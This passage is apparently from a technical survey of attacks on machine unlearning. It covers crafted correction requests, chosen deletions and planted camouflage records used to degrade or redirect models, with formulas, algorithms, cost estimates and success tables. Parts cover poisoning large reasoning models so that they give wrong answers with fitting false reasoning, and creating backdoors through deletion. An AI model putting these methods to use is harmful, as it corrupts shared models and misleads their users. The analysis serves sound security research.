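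$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_P} \; \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}\big[\, \text{the unlearned model labels } x_s \text{ as } y_s \,\big] \quad \text{subject to } \lVert \delta_p \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a search no direction. The researchers therefore minimise a smoother loss on the raw class scores f:

$$\Psi = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \max\Big( \max_{c \ne y_s} f_c(x_s, \theta_u) - f_{y_s}(x_s, \theta_u), \; -\beta \Big)$$

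Suppose the model gives a picture a score of 5 for "bird" and 3 for "dog", with every other class lower, and the attacker wants "dog". The loss is 2. It drops below zero when "dog" overtakes "bird", and it stops falling once "dog" leads by β, so the search does no more work on that picture.

The corrections affect Ψ through the unlearned parameters. With Z for the original records, Z̃ for the corrected ones and G for summed gradients, the provider computes θᵤ = θ − H⁻¹(G(Z̃) − G(Z)). The attack then runs as follows:

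1. Start from random corrections within the limit.
2. Form the corrected records and compute θᵤ.
3. Compute Ψ on the target inputs at θᵤ.
4. Move each correction against the gradient of Ψ.
5. Cut any entry that exceeds ε back to the limit, and return to step 2.

Write r for the gradient of Ψ with respect to the parameters, taken at θᵤ. The chain rule gives the gradient for step 4:

$$\nabla_{\delta_p} \Psi = \big[ \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(x_p - \delta_p, \theta) \big]^{\top} H^{-1} r$$

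The gradient through a first-order update has the same form, with the rate τ in place of H⁻¹. Hessian-vector products are enough to approximate H⁻¹r, but each round needs two solves with H. The first gives θᵤ and the second gives H⁻¹r. The second can't start until the first finishes, because r depends on θᵤ.

### Success rates

Qian and colleagues tested the attack on five unlearning methods, running 60 rounds against SISA and 180 against each of the others. In the main test on approximate methods, the attack aimed to make a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classify birds as dogs. When the attacker corrected 3,000 training images (6%), the attack success rate was about 76% against the first-order update. It was 79% against unrolling SGD, in which the provider adds back the records' gradients computed at the initial weights. Against amnesiac unlearning, in which the provider saves the parameter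 changes from each training batch and later subtracts some of them, it was 87%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the first two methods, but it succeeded 36.5% of the time against amnesiac unlearning when the attacker corrected 10% of the images.

The next table gives attack success rates, in per cent, by the share of training images corrected. Dogfish has 1,800 training images, each reduced to 2,048 numbers. The Tiny ImageNet test used 50 classes and a looser limit of 16/255.

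| Data and unlearning method | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SISA, three of five shards attacked | 52.5 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| Dogfish, first-order update | 65.0 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Dogfish, unrolling SGD | 62.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, first-order update | 53.9 | 56.3 | 62.5 | not tested |

These rates come from few attempts. The error margins reported for SISA and Dogfish are consistent with 40 attempts per setting, so a reported 75% is compatible with a true rate of about 61% to 89%. The stronger attacks are also easier to notice because they lower test accuracy more. On Dogfish, test accuracy after the first-order update was 88.6% when the attacker corrected 4% of the images and 77.2% when the attacker corrected 8%.

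The result for SISA shows that exact unlearning does not prevent this attack. SISA retrains the affected shards on the corrected records, so the attacker has in effect poisoned the training set through the correction service. The shard models decide by majority vote, so the attacker has to change the output of most of them. Attacking all five shards raised the success rate at 4% from 52.5% to 72%.

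The paper gives no numerical success rate for the second-order update, the case it works out in most detail. A graph shows the rate rising as the limit grows from 4/255 to 32/255, with 4% of the images corrected. Readers therefore can't tell from the published numbers whether second-order unlearning is easier or harder to attack than first-order unlearning.

An attacker without access to the model can compute the corrections on a surrogate. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, when the attacker corrected 8% of the CIFAR-10 images. The paper does not name the unlearning method for this test.

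| Surrogate model | Hidden ResNet-18 | Hidden VGG-16 | Hidden MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80 | 56 | 89 |
| VGG-16 | 84 | 71 | 93 |
| MobileNetV2 | 58 | 43 | 85 |

Guessing the right architecture mattered less than having a good surrogate. VGG-16 was the best surrogate against all three hidden models, including the ResNet-18. MobileNetV2 was the worst surrogate and the easiest target, and the researchers suggest they had trained it less well than the others.

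### What the theorem bounds

Qian and colleagues support the second-order attack with a theorem. Let L(D, θ) be the loss on the original training set and L(D̃, θ) the loss on the corrected one. The theorem states that

$$\lVert \nabla L(\tilde D, \theta_u) - \nabla L(D, \theta) \rVert_2 \;\le\; \xi_1^2 \, \xi_2 \, d^2 \varepsilon^2 P^2 \, \lVert H^{-1} \rVert_2^2$$

Here d is the number of features in a record, ξ₁ limits how fast a record's gradient changes with its contents, and ξ₂ limits how fast the Hessian changes with the parameters. The researchers conclude that larger corrections make a model less robust to the attack.

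That conclusion does not follow. The gradient ∇L(D, θ) is zero at the trained parameters, so the left side is the gradient of the corrected loss that remains after unlearning. If that gradient is zero, retraining on the corrected data could have ended at the same parameters. The theorem therefore limits the error of the unlearning update, and it does not include the target inputs or the attacker's label.

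A small example shows that an attack can succeed while the bound is zero. The theorem requires records of length at most 1, so the example divides the earlier five numbers by ten, which gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. The fitted value is their mean, 0.4. A service labels any number above the fitted value "large" and any number below it "small", and an attacker wants 0.39 to become "large". The attacker asks the service to correct 1.0 to 0.9. The second-order update moves the fitted value to 0.38, so the attack succeeds. The Hessian is constant in this model, so ξ₂ and therefore the bound are zero, however large the correction.

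An upper bound that grows with ε also doesn't prove that damage grows with ε, since the actual change may stay far below the bound. The researchers' own experiment, in which the success rate rose with ε, is better evidence for their conclusion.

### Counting the operations

An attacker can use the inverse Hessian at every step of the search, only once, or not at all. To compare these options, suppose the training set has 50,000 records, the attacker submits 100 of them, the search takes 1,000 steps, and one solve takes 20 Hessian-vector products.

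With one new solve at each step, the attacker computes 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 Hessian-vector products. The exact gradient needs two solves per step, or 40,000 products. If each product covers all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training records, that makes 2 billion single-record products. Qian and colleagues trained their models for 20 passes over the data, which takes a million single-record gradients for CIFAR-10. A Hessian-vector product takes at least as long as a gradient, so planning the attack would need about 2,000 times as much computation as training the model. Estimating each product from 500 random records cuts this to about 20 times but adds noise. The actual attack took 180 steps rather than 1,000. The paper does not give the number of solver iterations, but at 20 products per solve the attack would need 7,200.

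The attacker can avoid most of this work by assuming that the slope of the target loss stays the same as the model moves. They solve once, at the original parameters, for s = H⁻¹∇Ψ(θ). The effect of a set of corrections on the target loss is then approximately

$$\Psi(\theta_u) - \Psi(\theta) \approx - \, s \cdot \big( G(\tilde Z) - G(Z) \big)$$

For a deletion, G(Z̃) is zero, so the estimated effect of deleting a record is the dot product of s with that record's gradient. Scoring every candidate takes 20 products, plus one gradient per record. The vector s can also guide a search over pixels, because each step then needs only a mixed derivative on the submitted records. It can also help design records to plant before training, and the 2024 backdoor attack UBA-Inf uses influence estimates this way. The estimate becomes unreliable if the model's parameters change a lot. In the bird and dog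 example, the slope changes abruptly if a third class, say "cat", overtakes "bird" as the parameters change.

The last plan treats the provider's update as a single first-order step. Each step of the attack then requires only a mixed derivative on the submitted records, without solving a linear system.

| Plan | Solves | Products over the full training set | Products on single records |
|---|---|---|---|
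| New solves at every step | 2,000 | 40,000 | 2 billion |
| One solve, reused to score 50,000 records | 1 | 20 | 1 million, plus 50,000 gradients |
| One solve, reused for 1,000 steps on 100 records | 1 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| First-order step, 1,000 steps on 100 records | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

The last column counts a mixed derivative as one product. Every pixel search also needs ordinary gradients on targets and submitted records, which the table leaves out.

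The attacker does best by planning with the update the provider actually uses, so more computation doesn't always give a better plan. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has curvature 10 along the first and 1 along the second. The attacker wants to raise a target loss whose gradient is (1, 1), and can delete either record A, with gradient (3, 0), or record B, with gradient (0, 2). If the provider unlearns by gradient ascent with step size η, deleting A raises the target loss by 3η and deleting B raises it by 2η, so A is the better choice. If the provider uses a second-order update, A raises the loss by 0.3 and B by 2, so B is better. An attacker who plans with gradient ascent against a second-order provider therefore raises the loss by 0.3 instead of 2, while one who plans with the inverse Hessian against a provider that runs gradient ascent raises it by 2η instead of 3η.

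### What the solvers leave out

An attacker who knows that the provider uses a second-order update still has to match the provider's approximations. Conjugate gradient, the first of the two common solvers, loses accuracy when it stops early. For the same two curvatures and v = (1, 1), the exact answer is (0.1, 1). The first iteration moves along v to about (0.18, 0.18), where the quadratic that the method minimises is lowest on that line. This is only 18% of the correct movement along the flatter parameter. The second iteration takes a direction chosen so that it doesn't undo the first, and reaches (0.1, 1). In exact arithmetic, the method needs one iteration for each distinct curvature value. A deep network has far too many distinct values for 20 iterations to be enough, and the remaining error lies mostly in the flat directions.

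The other solver, the truncated series used in LiSSA, has the same weakness. If the Hessian is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1, J rounds recover a share 1 − (1 − h)^(J+1) of the correct movement in a direction with curvature h. In the two-parameter example, the scaled curvatures are 1 and 0.1, so 20 rounds recover all of the movement in the first direction and 89% in the second. In a direction with curvature 0.001, 20 rounds recover 2%, while the 5,000 rounds that Koh and Liang used would recover 99.3%.

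Both solvers can fail if the loss curves downwards in some direction. The function that conjugate gradient minimises then has no lowest point, and the terms of the series grow instead of shrinking. The usual remedy is damping, which means adding a constant λ to every curvature and inverting H + λI instead of H. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (Thakur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes damping as a guarantee that the matrix is invertible and positive definite, and mentions 0.01 as a common value. The guarantee holds only if λ is larger than the size of the most negative curvature. For example, adding 0.01 to a curvature of −0.05 leaves it negative.

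Damping also shrinks the update, mostly in flat directions. With λ = 0.01, the update shrinks by about 1% in a direction with curvature 1 and by half in one with curvature 0.01. Where the curvature is 0.001, the multiplier on the gradient falls from 1,000 to 91. If λ is much larger than all the curvatures, H + λI is almost λI, so the update is almost gradient ascent with rate 1/λ. A first-order plan should therefore work well against a provider that damps heavily.

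Providers also look for ways to reuse a solve. After one deletion, Thakur and colleagues delete a similar record by repeating the first update, multiplied by (1 + α)/(1 − s), where α is the correlation between the two records and s measures the first record's influence on its own loss. They report that this is 82 times faster than the standard influence update. But s is usually close to zero in a large training set, so for two identical records the formula makes the second update twice as large as the first, when the two should be about equal. The derivation uses the Hessian of the total loss where it needs the Hessian of the second record's loss alone. Someone who requested the deletion of near-duplicates could push such a model about 50% too far in total.

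### When influence estimates fail

How much these errors matter to an attacker depends on the provider's unlearning method. Against a second-order unlearner, the attacker only has to predict the update that the provider's formula produces, even if that formula is a poor estimate of retraining. If the provider uses SISA or full retraining, an attacker who plans with influence functions needs the estimate to match the retrained model.

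One reason for a mismatch is that the loss of a deep network isn't convex. In a direction with curvature −0.1, a gradient of 1 gives a step of −10 without damping and +10 with damping of 0.2. The same influence formula can therefore predict that a deletion moves the model in opposite directions, depending on the damping.

The estimate also assumes training has reached an optimum. Suppose training on the records 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 stops early, at 5 instead of 4. The gradient on the record 10 is −5, and the Newton step for deleting it gives 5 − 5/4 = 3.75, while retraining without it gives 2.5. The whole error comes from the nonzero gradient of the training loss at the point where training stopped.

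Large forget sets cause a further error. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) derives the distance between the original and the retrained model and shows that the influence formula omits a term that grows with the square of that distance. If doubling the number of deletions moves the model twice as far, the omitted term roughly quadruples.

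Researchers have known about such problems for years. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that influence estimates in deep networks can be fragile and 2024 work showing that the estimates depend on the solver. Between those two, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* argued that the estimates are closer to the result of continued training than to the result of retraining. In this continued training, the current model is trained further with the weight on one record changed, while a penalty keeps its parameters and outputs near their present values.

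Wu and colleagues provide newer evidence from a test of honest deletion. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and chose 5,000 random images to forget. They multiplied the gradient on these images by the inverse Hessian, using at most 20 iterations of damped conjugate gradient, then used mixed derivatives to turn the result into pixel changes. An attacker uses the same operations against a second-order update. Wu and colleagues aimed to bring the model close to one retrained without the 5,000 images by training it briefly on the changed images.

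The method failed this test with all three pairs of random seeds. In the run the researchers examined most closely, the best version still classified all the forgotten images correctly, whereas the retrained model classified 94.6% of them correctly. With a version that preserved accuracy, the results changed for only one more image in 1,024 among the forgotten images than among the retained ones. Pixel changes large enough to clearly separate the two groups also substantially reduced test accuracy.

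The same study compared the influence-based direction with a first-order one as starting points for a search for adversarial examples. The first-order start came from the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the loss gradient. Both starts led to a success rate of about 57%, so the inverse Hessian added about a minute of computation for no visible gain.

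These results don't rule out influence-based attacks. Wu and colleagues limit their conclusions to random deletion, and an attacker who wants to flip one label has an easier task than someone who has to reproduce a retrained model. Their audit of the public code is useful to anyone checking a published attack, because errors like those they found make an experiment weak evidence about the mathematics it is supposed to test. The code computed pixel changes on randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled images but applied them to the originals, so a change meant for one pixel could land on another. The accompanying changes to the labels were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them away.

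### A first-order plan against influence-based unlearners

The most direct evidence on planning attacks with less computation comes from graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts on a social platform, using each node's features and links. In *Attack by Unlearning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) designed OptimAttack, which plans an attack with a single gradient step. They tested it on two unlearning methods that use influence functions, GIF and CEU, and on a third that uses gradient ascent. CEU also has theoretical guarantees.

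A graph provider can only delete nodes that exist, so the attacker can't submit invented records as in the attack of Huang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues contrast this restriction with attacks such as *FedMUA* (2025), which they place among those whose requests need not match any training record. *FedMUA* targets federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In OptimAttack, the attacker creates nodes before training and later asks for their deletion. These nodes make up 5% of the graph, and each has five links.

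The attacker knows the graph but not the provider's model or unlearning method, and plans the attack as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model and use its predictions as labels for the nodes whose true labels are unknown.
2. Simulate the deletion of the planted nodes with one gradient step, which lowers the loss on the other labelled nodes and raises it on the planted ones.
3. Differentiate through this step and change the planted nodes' features and links so that the loss after deletion rises. Links either exist or don't, so during the search the attacker gives each possible link a strength between 0 and 1.
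4. After 200 rounds, keep the five strongest links of each planted node and drop the rest.

The attack loss also includes a term that penalizes damage when someone else's nodes are deleted. The published algorithm holds the surrogate's trained parameters fixed throughout the search, so the plan also leaves out how changing the planted nodes would change training.

The table shows accuracy after unlearning, in per cent, averaged over five runs. Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Flickr are standard test graphs.

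| Unlearner | Graph | No planted nodes | Random planted nodes | OptimAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | Cora | 84.6 | 84.4 | 61.0 |
| GIF | Citeseer | 72.0 | 73.6 | 20.7 |
| GIF | Pubmed | 81.8 | 77.8 | 24.4 |
| GIF | Flickr | 43.5 | 43.5 | 28.6 |
| CEU | Cora | 81.9 | 82.4 | 58.0 |
| CEU | Citeseer | 70.8 | 73.2 | 22.8 |
| CEU | Pubmed | 79.6 | 38.5 | 21.5 |
| CEU | Flickr | 44.4 | 43.2 | 28.6 |
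| Gradient ascent | Cora | 81.8 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| Gradient ascent | Citeseer | 68.1 | 46.1 | 41.4 |
| Gradient ascent | Pubmed | 81.6 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Gradient ascent | Flickr | 43.4 | 43.2 | 30.1 |

Zhang and colleagues measure the drop in accuracy from before unlearning to after it, which is 59.1 points for GIF on Pubmed. Measured from the accuracy after an ordinary deletion, the drop is 57.4 points. This is close to the accuracy drop as defined earlier, although the paper does not say how many nodes the ordinary deletion removed. The damage is hard to see before the deletion. On Citeseer, the model with planted nodes was 73.8% accurate before GIF ran, compared with 73.6% for a model without them.

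An attack planned without an inverse Hessian can thus severely damage unlearners that use one, possibly because the search produces nodes with large gradients, which move the model a long way whether or not the update uses an inverse Hessian. The experiment doesn't show how much strength the attack loses by leaving out the inverse Hessian, because Zhang and colleagues did not run a version that includes it. They also used a two-layer network as both surrogate and target in the main test. They report that the attack transfers to two other graph architectures, but these are much smaller than the image classifiers on which influence estimates tend to fail.

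Planning contributed little to some of the damage. Planting random nodes was enough to bring CEU down to 38.5% on Pubmed, and against gradient ascent random nodes caused most of the loss on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Optimisation made the biggest difference against GIF, where random nodes were nearly harmless. The Flickr results are less certain because the standard deviation of 10 to 14 points is almost as large as the drop.

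The attacker also had more help than the threat description suggests. Zhang and colleagues chose the search's starting nodes by validation performance, using copies of existing nodes for GIF and CEU and random nodes for gradient ascent. An attacker who didn't know the unlearning method would have to guess which start to use.

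## Choosing which genuine training records to delete

An attacker who only chooses which genuine training records to delete submits nothing false, so the request passes any authenticity check. A provider that uses its own stored copies of the records instead of the submitted ones is no safer.

An attacker cannot run the unlearning procedure on every possible set of records because there are too many. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways to pick ten images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, and someone who contributed only 100 of them still has 17 trillion ways to pick ten. Attackers instead sample sets at random, score records one by one, or replace the yes-or-no choice of whether to delete each record with a continuous weight.

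Scoring works well in the model fitted to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 when an attacker may delete two numbers and wants the fitted value as high as possible. At θ = 4 the gradients are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6, and the second-order update raises θ by a fifth of each deleted record's gradient. The attacker therefore deletes 1 and 2. The update predicts a value of 4 + (3 + 2)/5 = 5, which is below the 5.67 that retraining gives, but no other pair gives a higher value.

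Adding up individual influence scores can fail when records duplicate each other. Suppose a parameter depends on only two training records, both equal to 10, and a penalty of 0.05 times the parameter's square pulls it towards zero. Training sets the parameter to 9.52. Retraining gives 9.09 after deleting one record and 0 after deleting both. The sum of the two influence estimates predicts 9.07 for deleting both, so the attacker would overlook the most damaging pair. A Newton step with the retain-set Hessian gives the correct 0, but the attacker must recompute that Hessian for every subset.

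### Sampling requests at random

For each forget-set size, Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of CIFAR-10 training images, used gradient ascent to unlearn each one, and measured the retain error, which is the share of retained images that the unlearned model misclassifies. The worst set of ten images gave a retain error of 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set, an accuracy drop of about 27 points. Forging records did far more damage, as their white-box attack with ten altered images caused a mean drop of 90.7 points. But 3,000 draws cover almost none of the possible sets, so a directed search might find worse ones.

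The experiment also suggests that, if honest requests resemble random draws, roughly one in every few thousand requests to delete ten images would do comparable harm by accident.

Selection worked best against gradient ascent when the forget set was small. This is probably because gradient ascent averages the gradients across the forget set, so an image with an unusually large gradient has a weight of one tenth in a set of ten but only one hundredth in a set of 100.

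Exact unlearning showed the opposite trend. Huang and colleagues drew 500 sets of each size, and the harm from the worst choice rose slightly as the sets grew. They explain that a larger forget set takes more data away from the model. A theorem in Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, fits this explanation. If θ_D is the model trained on all N records and θ_R the model retrained without k of them, then

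$$\lVert \theta_D - \theta_R \rVert_2 \le \frac{2L}{M} \cdot \frac{k}{N}$$

L limits how fast the loss on any record changes with the parameters, and M is the smallest curvature of that loss. For ten records out of 50,000, the distance is at most 0.0004 × L/M, whichever ten the attacker picks. A gradient ascent step with learning rate η, using an averaged gradient, can move the parameters by up to η × L regardless of the training set's size. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, so it is only a guide for deep networks.

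The two tests suggest that the approximate update, rather than the deletion of ten images, caused most of the 30.9% error. They are weaker evidence of how much harm exact unlearning can do. Retraining minimises the loss on the retain set, so a well-trained model will usually have a low retain error whatever the attacker deletes. Damage from missing data is more likely to appear on new inputs, which retain error doesn't measure.

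### Continuous deletion weights

Zhao and colleagues measured errors on chosen test inputs instead. In their static attack, the attacker submits all the deletion requests at once. With white-box access, the attacker gives each of the P available records a variable ωₚ (1 to delete, 0 to keep) and looks for the values that minimise an attack loss on the unlearned model. The loss compares raw class scores, much as Ψ does in Qian and colleagues' correction attack.

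A gradient can't guide a search over zeros and ones, so the researchers let ωₚ take any value between 0 and 1 and pass it through a steep S-shaped curve. For a deletion under the second-order update, this gives

$$\theta_u = \theta + H^{-1} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \sigma(\omega_p)\, g_p, \qquad \sigma(\omega) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varphi(2\omega - 1)}}$$

where gₚ is the gradient of the loss on record p and φ sets the steepness. With φ = 10, a variable of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.12, 0.6 gives 0.88 and 0.9 gives 0.9997. After the search, the attacker deletes the records whose variable is at least 0.5.

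The chain rule shows how this search relates to influence scores. If r is the gradient of the attack loss at θᵤ, the derivative for one record is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \omega_p} = 2\varphi\, \sigma(\omega_p)\big(1 - \sigma(\omega_p)\big)\; g_p^{\top} H^{-1} r$$

The last product is the influence score described earlier, except that the search evaluates r at the unlearned parameters and updates it as the weights change. With φ = 10, the factor in front of the product drops steeply, from 5 at ω = 0.5 to 0.007 at ω = 0.9, so the search rarely reverses an early choice.

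The table gives attack success rates (%), where success means that the unlearned model assigns a label chosen by the attacker. Each rate is a mean over ten trials. The Diabetes dataset contains 70,692 survey responses.

| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random choice | Diabetes, optimised | CIFAR-10, random choice | CIFAR-10, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order update | 4 | 100 | 8 | 80 |
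| Second-order update | 6 | 100 | 10 | 82 |
| Unrolling SGD | 4 | 100 | 6 | 78 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 8 | 98 | 4 | 74 |
| SISA | 47 | 74 | 13 | 67 |

The SISA rows show that choosing which genuine records to delete can cause targeted errors even when the provider retrains. On Diabetes, however, random deletions succeeded 47% of the time against SISA, so optimisation added only 27 points. Random deletions may have done this well because retraining alone flips borderline predictions. The main text doesn't state how many records each attack in the table deleted, which prevents a comparison of damage per deletion.

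In one test, Zhao and colleagues deleted between 1% and 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the class under attack. If the percentages refer to all 50,000 images, 5% is half of that class. The attack succeeded more often as more images were deleted, while random deletions from the same class had little effect. In another test, they grouped each class into clusters of similar records and deleted the same number from each cluster. This did more harm when the clusters held fewer points, and so had less redundancy, as the example with two identical records would suggest.

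An attacker who wants to make a model less fair between groups may not need to optimise the choice of records to delete. In a test on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, deleting random records of white defendants, the smaller of the two groups, increased two standard measures of unfairness.

The damage may be hard to confine to one target. After a successful attack on a test input, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the same deletions also caused the targeted error on 50 similar inputs. The deletions caused it on all 50 for Diabetes with unrolling SGD, and on 85% for CIFAR-10 with amnesiac unlearning. The rates for randomly chosen groups were lower but still high, which suggests broad damage that a provider could notice. The main text does not report overall accuracy after the attacks.

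The same paper measures how much an attacker loses by planning without the inverse Hessian, a question the graph experiments with OptimAttack left open. On Diabetes, records chosen for a first-order update succeeded 88% of the time against a second-order provider, compared with 100% for records chosen with the second-order formula. The 88% figure has a margin of 8 points, so the true loss could be close to zero. Records chosen with the second-order formula also succeeded 100% of the time against a first-order provider. Diabetes is a small tabular problem on which most attacks reach the maximum success rate, and the result may not hold for deep networks.

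*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an attack that creates a backdoor by deleting some of the attacker's own unpoisoned records.

### Interfering with a stream of requests

Zhao and colleagues also designed a sequential attack, in which the attacker alters other people's requests as they arrive, so it does not belong with attacks that only select records. The attacker owns no training data but sees each request to add, modify or delete a record, and must decide at once whether to interfere. If the request adds or modifies a record, the attacker slightly changes the new contents. If it deletes a record, the attacker turns it into a modification, so the provider keeps an altered version of a record that its owner wanted removed.

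The attacker wants to steer the model towards a target model θ_tar, obtained earlier with the static attack, while interfering as rarely as possible. With kₜ = 1 when the attacker interferes at step t and 0 otherwise, the objective is

$$\min \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{t} \gamma^t \lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_{\text{tar}} \rVert_2 + \sum_{t} k_t$$

where γ makes later steps count less. A neural network takes the current model and request and returns a proposed change with a probability. The attacker makes the change if the probability is at least 0.5. Reinforcement learning trains this network on simulated requests, drawn from the distribution of those the attacker has seen.

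The tests used 300 requests under first-order unlearning on three small problems: synthetic data, census records, and handwritten 1s and 7s. The attacked model moved steadily closer to the target model, while random changes and unaltered requests didn't bring it close. The results are graphs of the distance between the two models' parameters, so they don't show how many predictions changed.

### Deleting a victim input's neighbours

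An attacker can also choose deletions that make a model easier to fool with small perturbations at test time. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUA (Adversarial Unlearning Attack), which targets models that had adversarial training, meaning they were trained on perturbed inputs to make them robust. The attacker deletes training records close to a victim input, preferring those in the direction a perturbation would push that input.

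AdvUA measures closeness in the network's last representation layer, the vector it computes just before its prediction. Let d₁ to d_K be the distances from the victim to its K nearest training records, and d_max the largest of them. The density measure is

$$D = -\lambda_1 \Big( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{d_i}{d_{\max} + \beta} \Big)^{-1} + \frac{1 - \lambda_1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i^2$$

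A high D means few training records surround the victim. The first term depends on the neighbours' relative distances and the second on their absolute distances. The weight λ₁ balances the two terms, and β prevents division by zero.

Suppose five records lie at distances 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 from a victim, with K = 3, λ₁ = 0.5 and β close to zero. The three nearest give a first term of 1.44 before weighting and a mean squared distance of 7, so D is 4.2. If the attacker deletes the two nearest records and the representation stays the same, the remaining distances are 4, 5 and 6, and D rises to 15.4.

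The alignment loss is the cosine of the angle between the direction from the victim to a neighbour and the direction that raises the victim's loss fastest:

$$A_i = \frac{(h_i - h_v) \cdot \nabla_h L}{\lVert h_i - h_v \rVert_2 \, \lVert \nabla_h L \rVert_2}$$

h_v and hᵢ are the representations of the victim and the neighbour. If the loss rises fastest along (1, 0), a neighbour in that direction scores 1, one at right angles scores 0, and one in the opposite direction scores −1. The attacker chooses deletions that maximise D minus λ₂ times the neighbours' mean alignment, summed over all victims. The minus sign makes sense if the mean covers the neighbours that remain, since deleting an aligned neighbour then raises the total. D and the mean alignment both depend on the unlearned model, so the researchers use a greedy search or continuous weights. The complexity and running times are in the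 full version of the paper.

The main experiments use first-order unlearning on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues picked "hard" inputs, which the model still classified correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and deleted up to 100 training images for each. With 100 deletions, about 88% of perturbed hard inputs fooled the model under either of two standard methods for computing the perturbation. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the rate was 90% with a third method. Random deletion did poorly, and deleting the nearest images in pixel space did only slightly better.

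These rates cover only selected victims, each with its own deletions, so they don't measure the drop in robust accuracy, the share of perturbed inputs that a model classifies correctly. Attacking 100 victims this way could require 10,000 deletions, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, unless the victims share neighbours. For random deletion, a graph in the paper shows robust accuracy falling on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the share of deleted training records grows from 2% to 10%.

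AdvUA also worked against SISA, with a success rate of about 66% on CIFAR-10 after 50 deletions. The paper reports no random-deletion baseline for this test, so some of these successes may come from retraining itself, as the results of random deletions on Diabetes suggest.

The ImageNet results are for models without adversarial training. The attacker chose the deletions and computed the perturbations on a ResNet-50, then used both against two other networks. On DenseNet-121, the success rate was 61% without deletions, 88% after 10 and 96% after 30. On VGG-19, it was 63% without deletions and 92% after 30. This test also didn't compare the chosen deletions with random ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of records.

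A theorem in the paper gives little support to the choice of records either. For n records drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions, it states that the expected number within squared distance q of a point x is at least

$$n \Big[ 1 - \frac{\sigma^2 d}{(q - \lVert \mu - x \rVert_2^2)^2} \Big]$$

This is false in general. With one dimension, μ = 0, σ = 1, x = 10 and q = 102, the formula gives a lower bound of 75% of the records, but the true share is 54%. Fewer records still mean lower density, because the expected number is n times a fixed probability, but this is equally true of random deletion.

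### Selecting records from a language model's training data

*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) again uses a one-off score, to attack large language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The attack succeeds only if the final answer is wrong and the written reasoning still fits it, as judged by another language model. The "exact" variant only selects training records, while the "adversarial" variant also appends a sequence of 20 tokens to each record, which makes it an attack with altered records.

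To plan the exact variant, the attacker writes a false line of reasoning and a wrong answer for each target question. The attack objective J is the log-probability of this text, plus a term that favours words typical of the false reasoning and discourages others. The researchers consider the relaxed second-order search too expensive for language models. They instead score each training record sᵢ by

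$$\text{score}_i = \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(s_i, \theta)$$

To a first approximation, gradient ascent on the record changes J by the learning rate times this score. The paper describes the selection as integer programming, but with a fixed number of deletions the attacker only has to sort the records by score and choose the highest.

Chen and colleagues start from the cosine between the two gradients, but simplify the search by not dividing by the gradients' lengths, which leaves the dot product. This changes which records the attacker prefers. If the target gradient is (1, 0), a record with gradient (10, 10) scores 10 and one with gradient (3, 0) scores 3, although only the second has the same direction as the target. Ranking by dot product favors records with a larger effect on J, but deleting them can change more elsewhere in the model.

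Both variants beat their random baselines on film reviews when the attacker deleted between 1% and 5% of the training data by gradient ascent. The adversarial variant was consistently stronger, with a reported threefold advantage over random changes at 5%. The paper gives the exact variant's success rates on reasoning models only in a graph. Each test used 20 target inputs.

The clearest measure of the effect of selection alone comes from a test of Mistral-7B, a language model, on questions about fictitious authors. The provider used RMU, which unlearns by changing the model's internal representations. Deleting the selected records removed nearly all of the model's measured overlap with the reference answers on the targeted data, while deleting random records removed about 38%.

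In the black-box test, the attacker used a surrogate model to select posts from a Twitter dataset, then requested their deletion from a model trained on film reviews. The attack transferred well between models, but the posts were not in the target's training set, so a provider that checked for this could have rejected the request.

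## Planting records before training and deleting them later

An attacker who can contribute training data can plant records designed for the attack instead of relying on genuine records they own. They can add harmful records, called poison, along with camouflage records that cancel the poison's effect, and later request deletion of the camouflage.

Suppose an attacker adds 16 and −8 to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The two new numbers average 4, so the fitted value stays at 4. The attacker then asks the provider to delete −8, and retraining on the remaining six numbers gives 36/6 = 6. A Newton step with the retain-set Hessian also gives 6, the full-data Hessian gives 5.71, and a first-order update at rate 0.1 gives 5.2. In this example, methods that approximate retraining more closely cause more harm.

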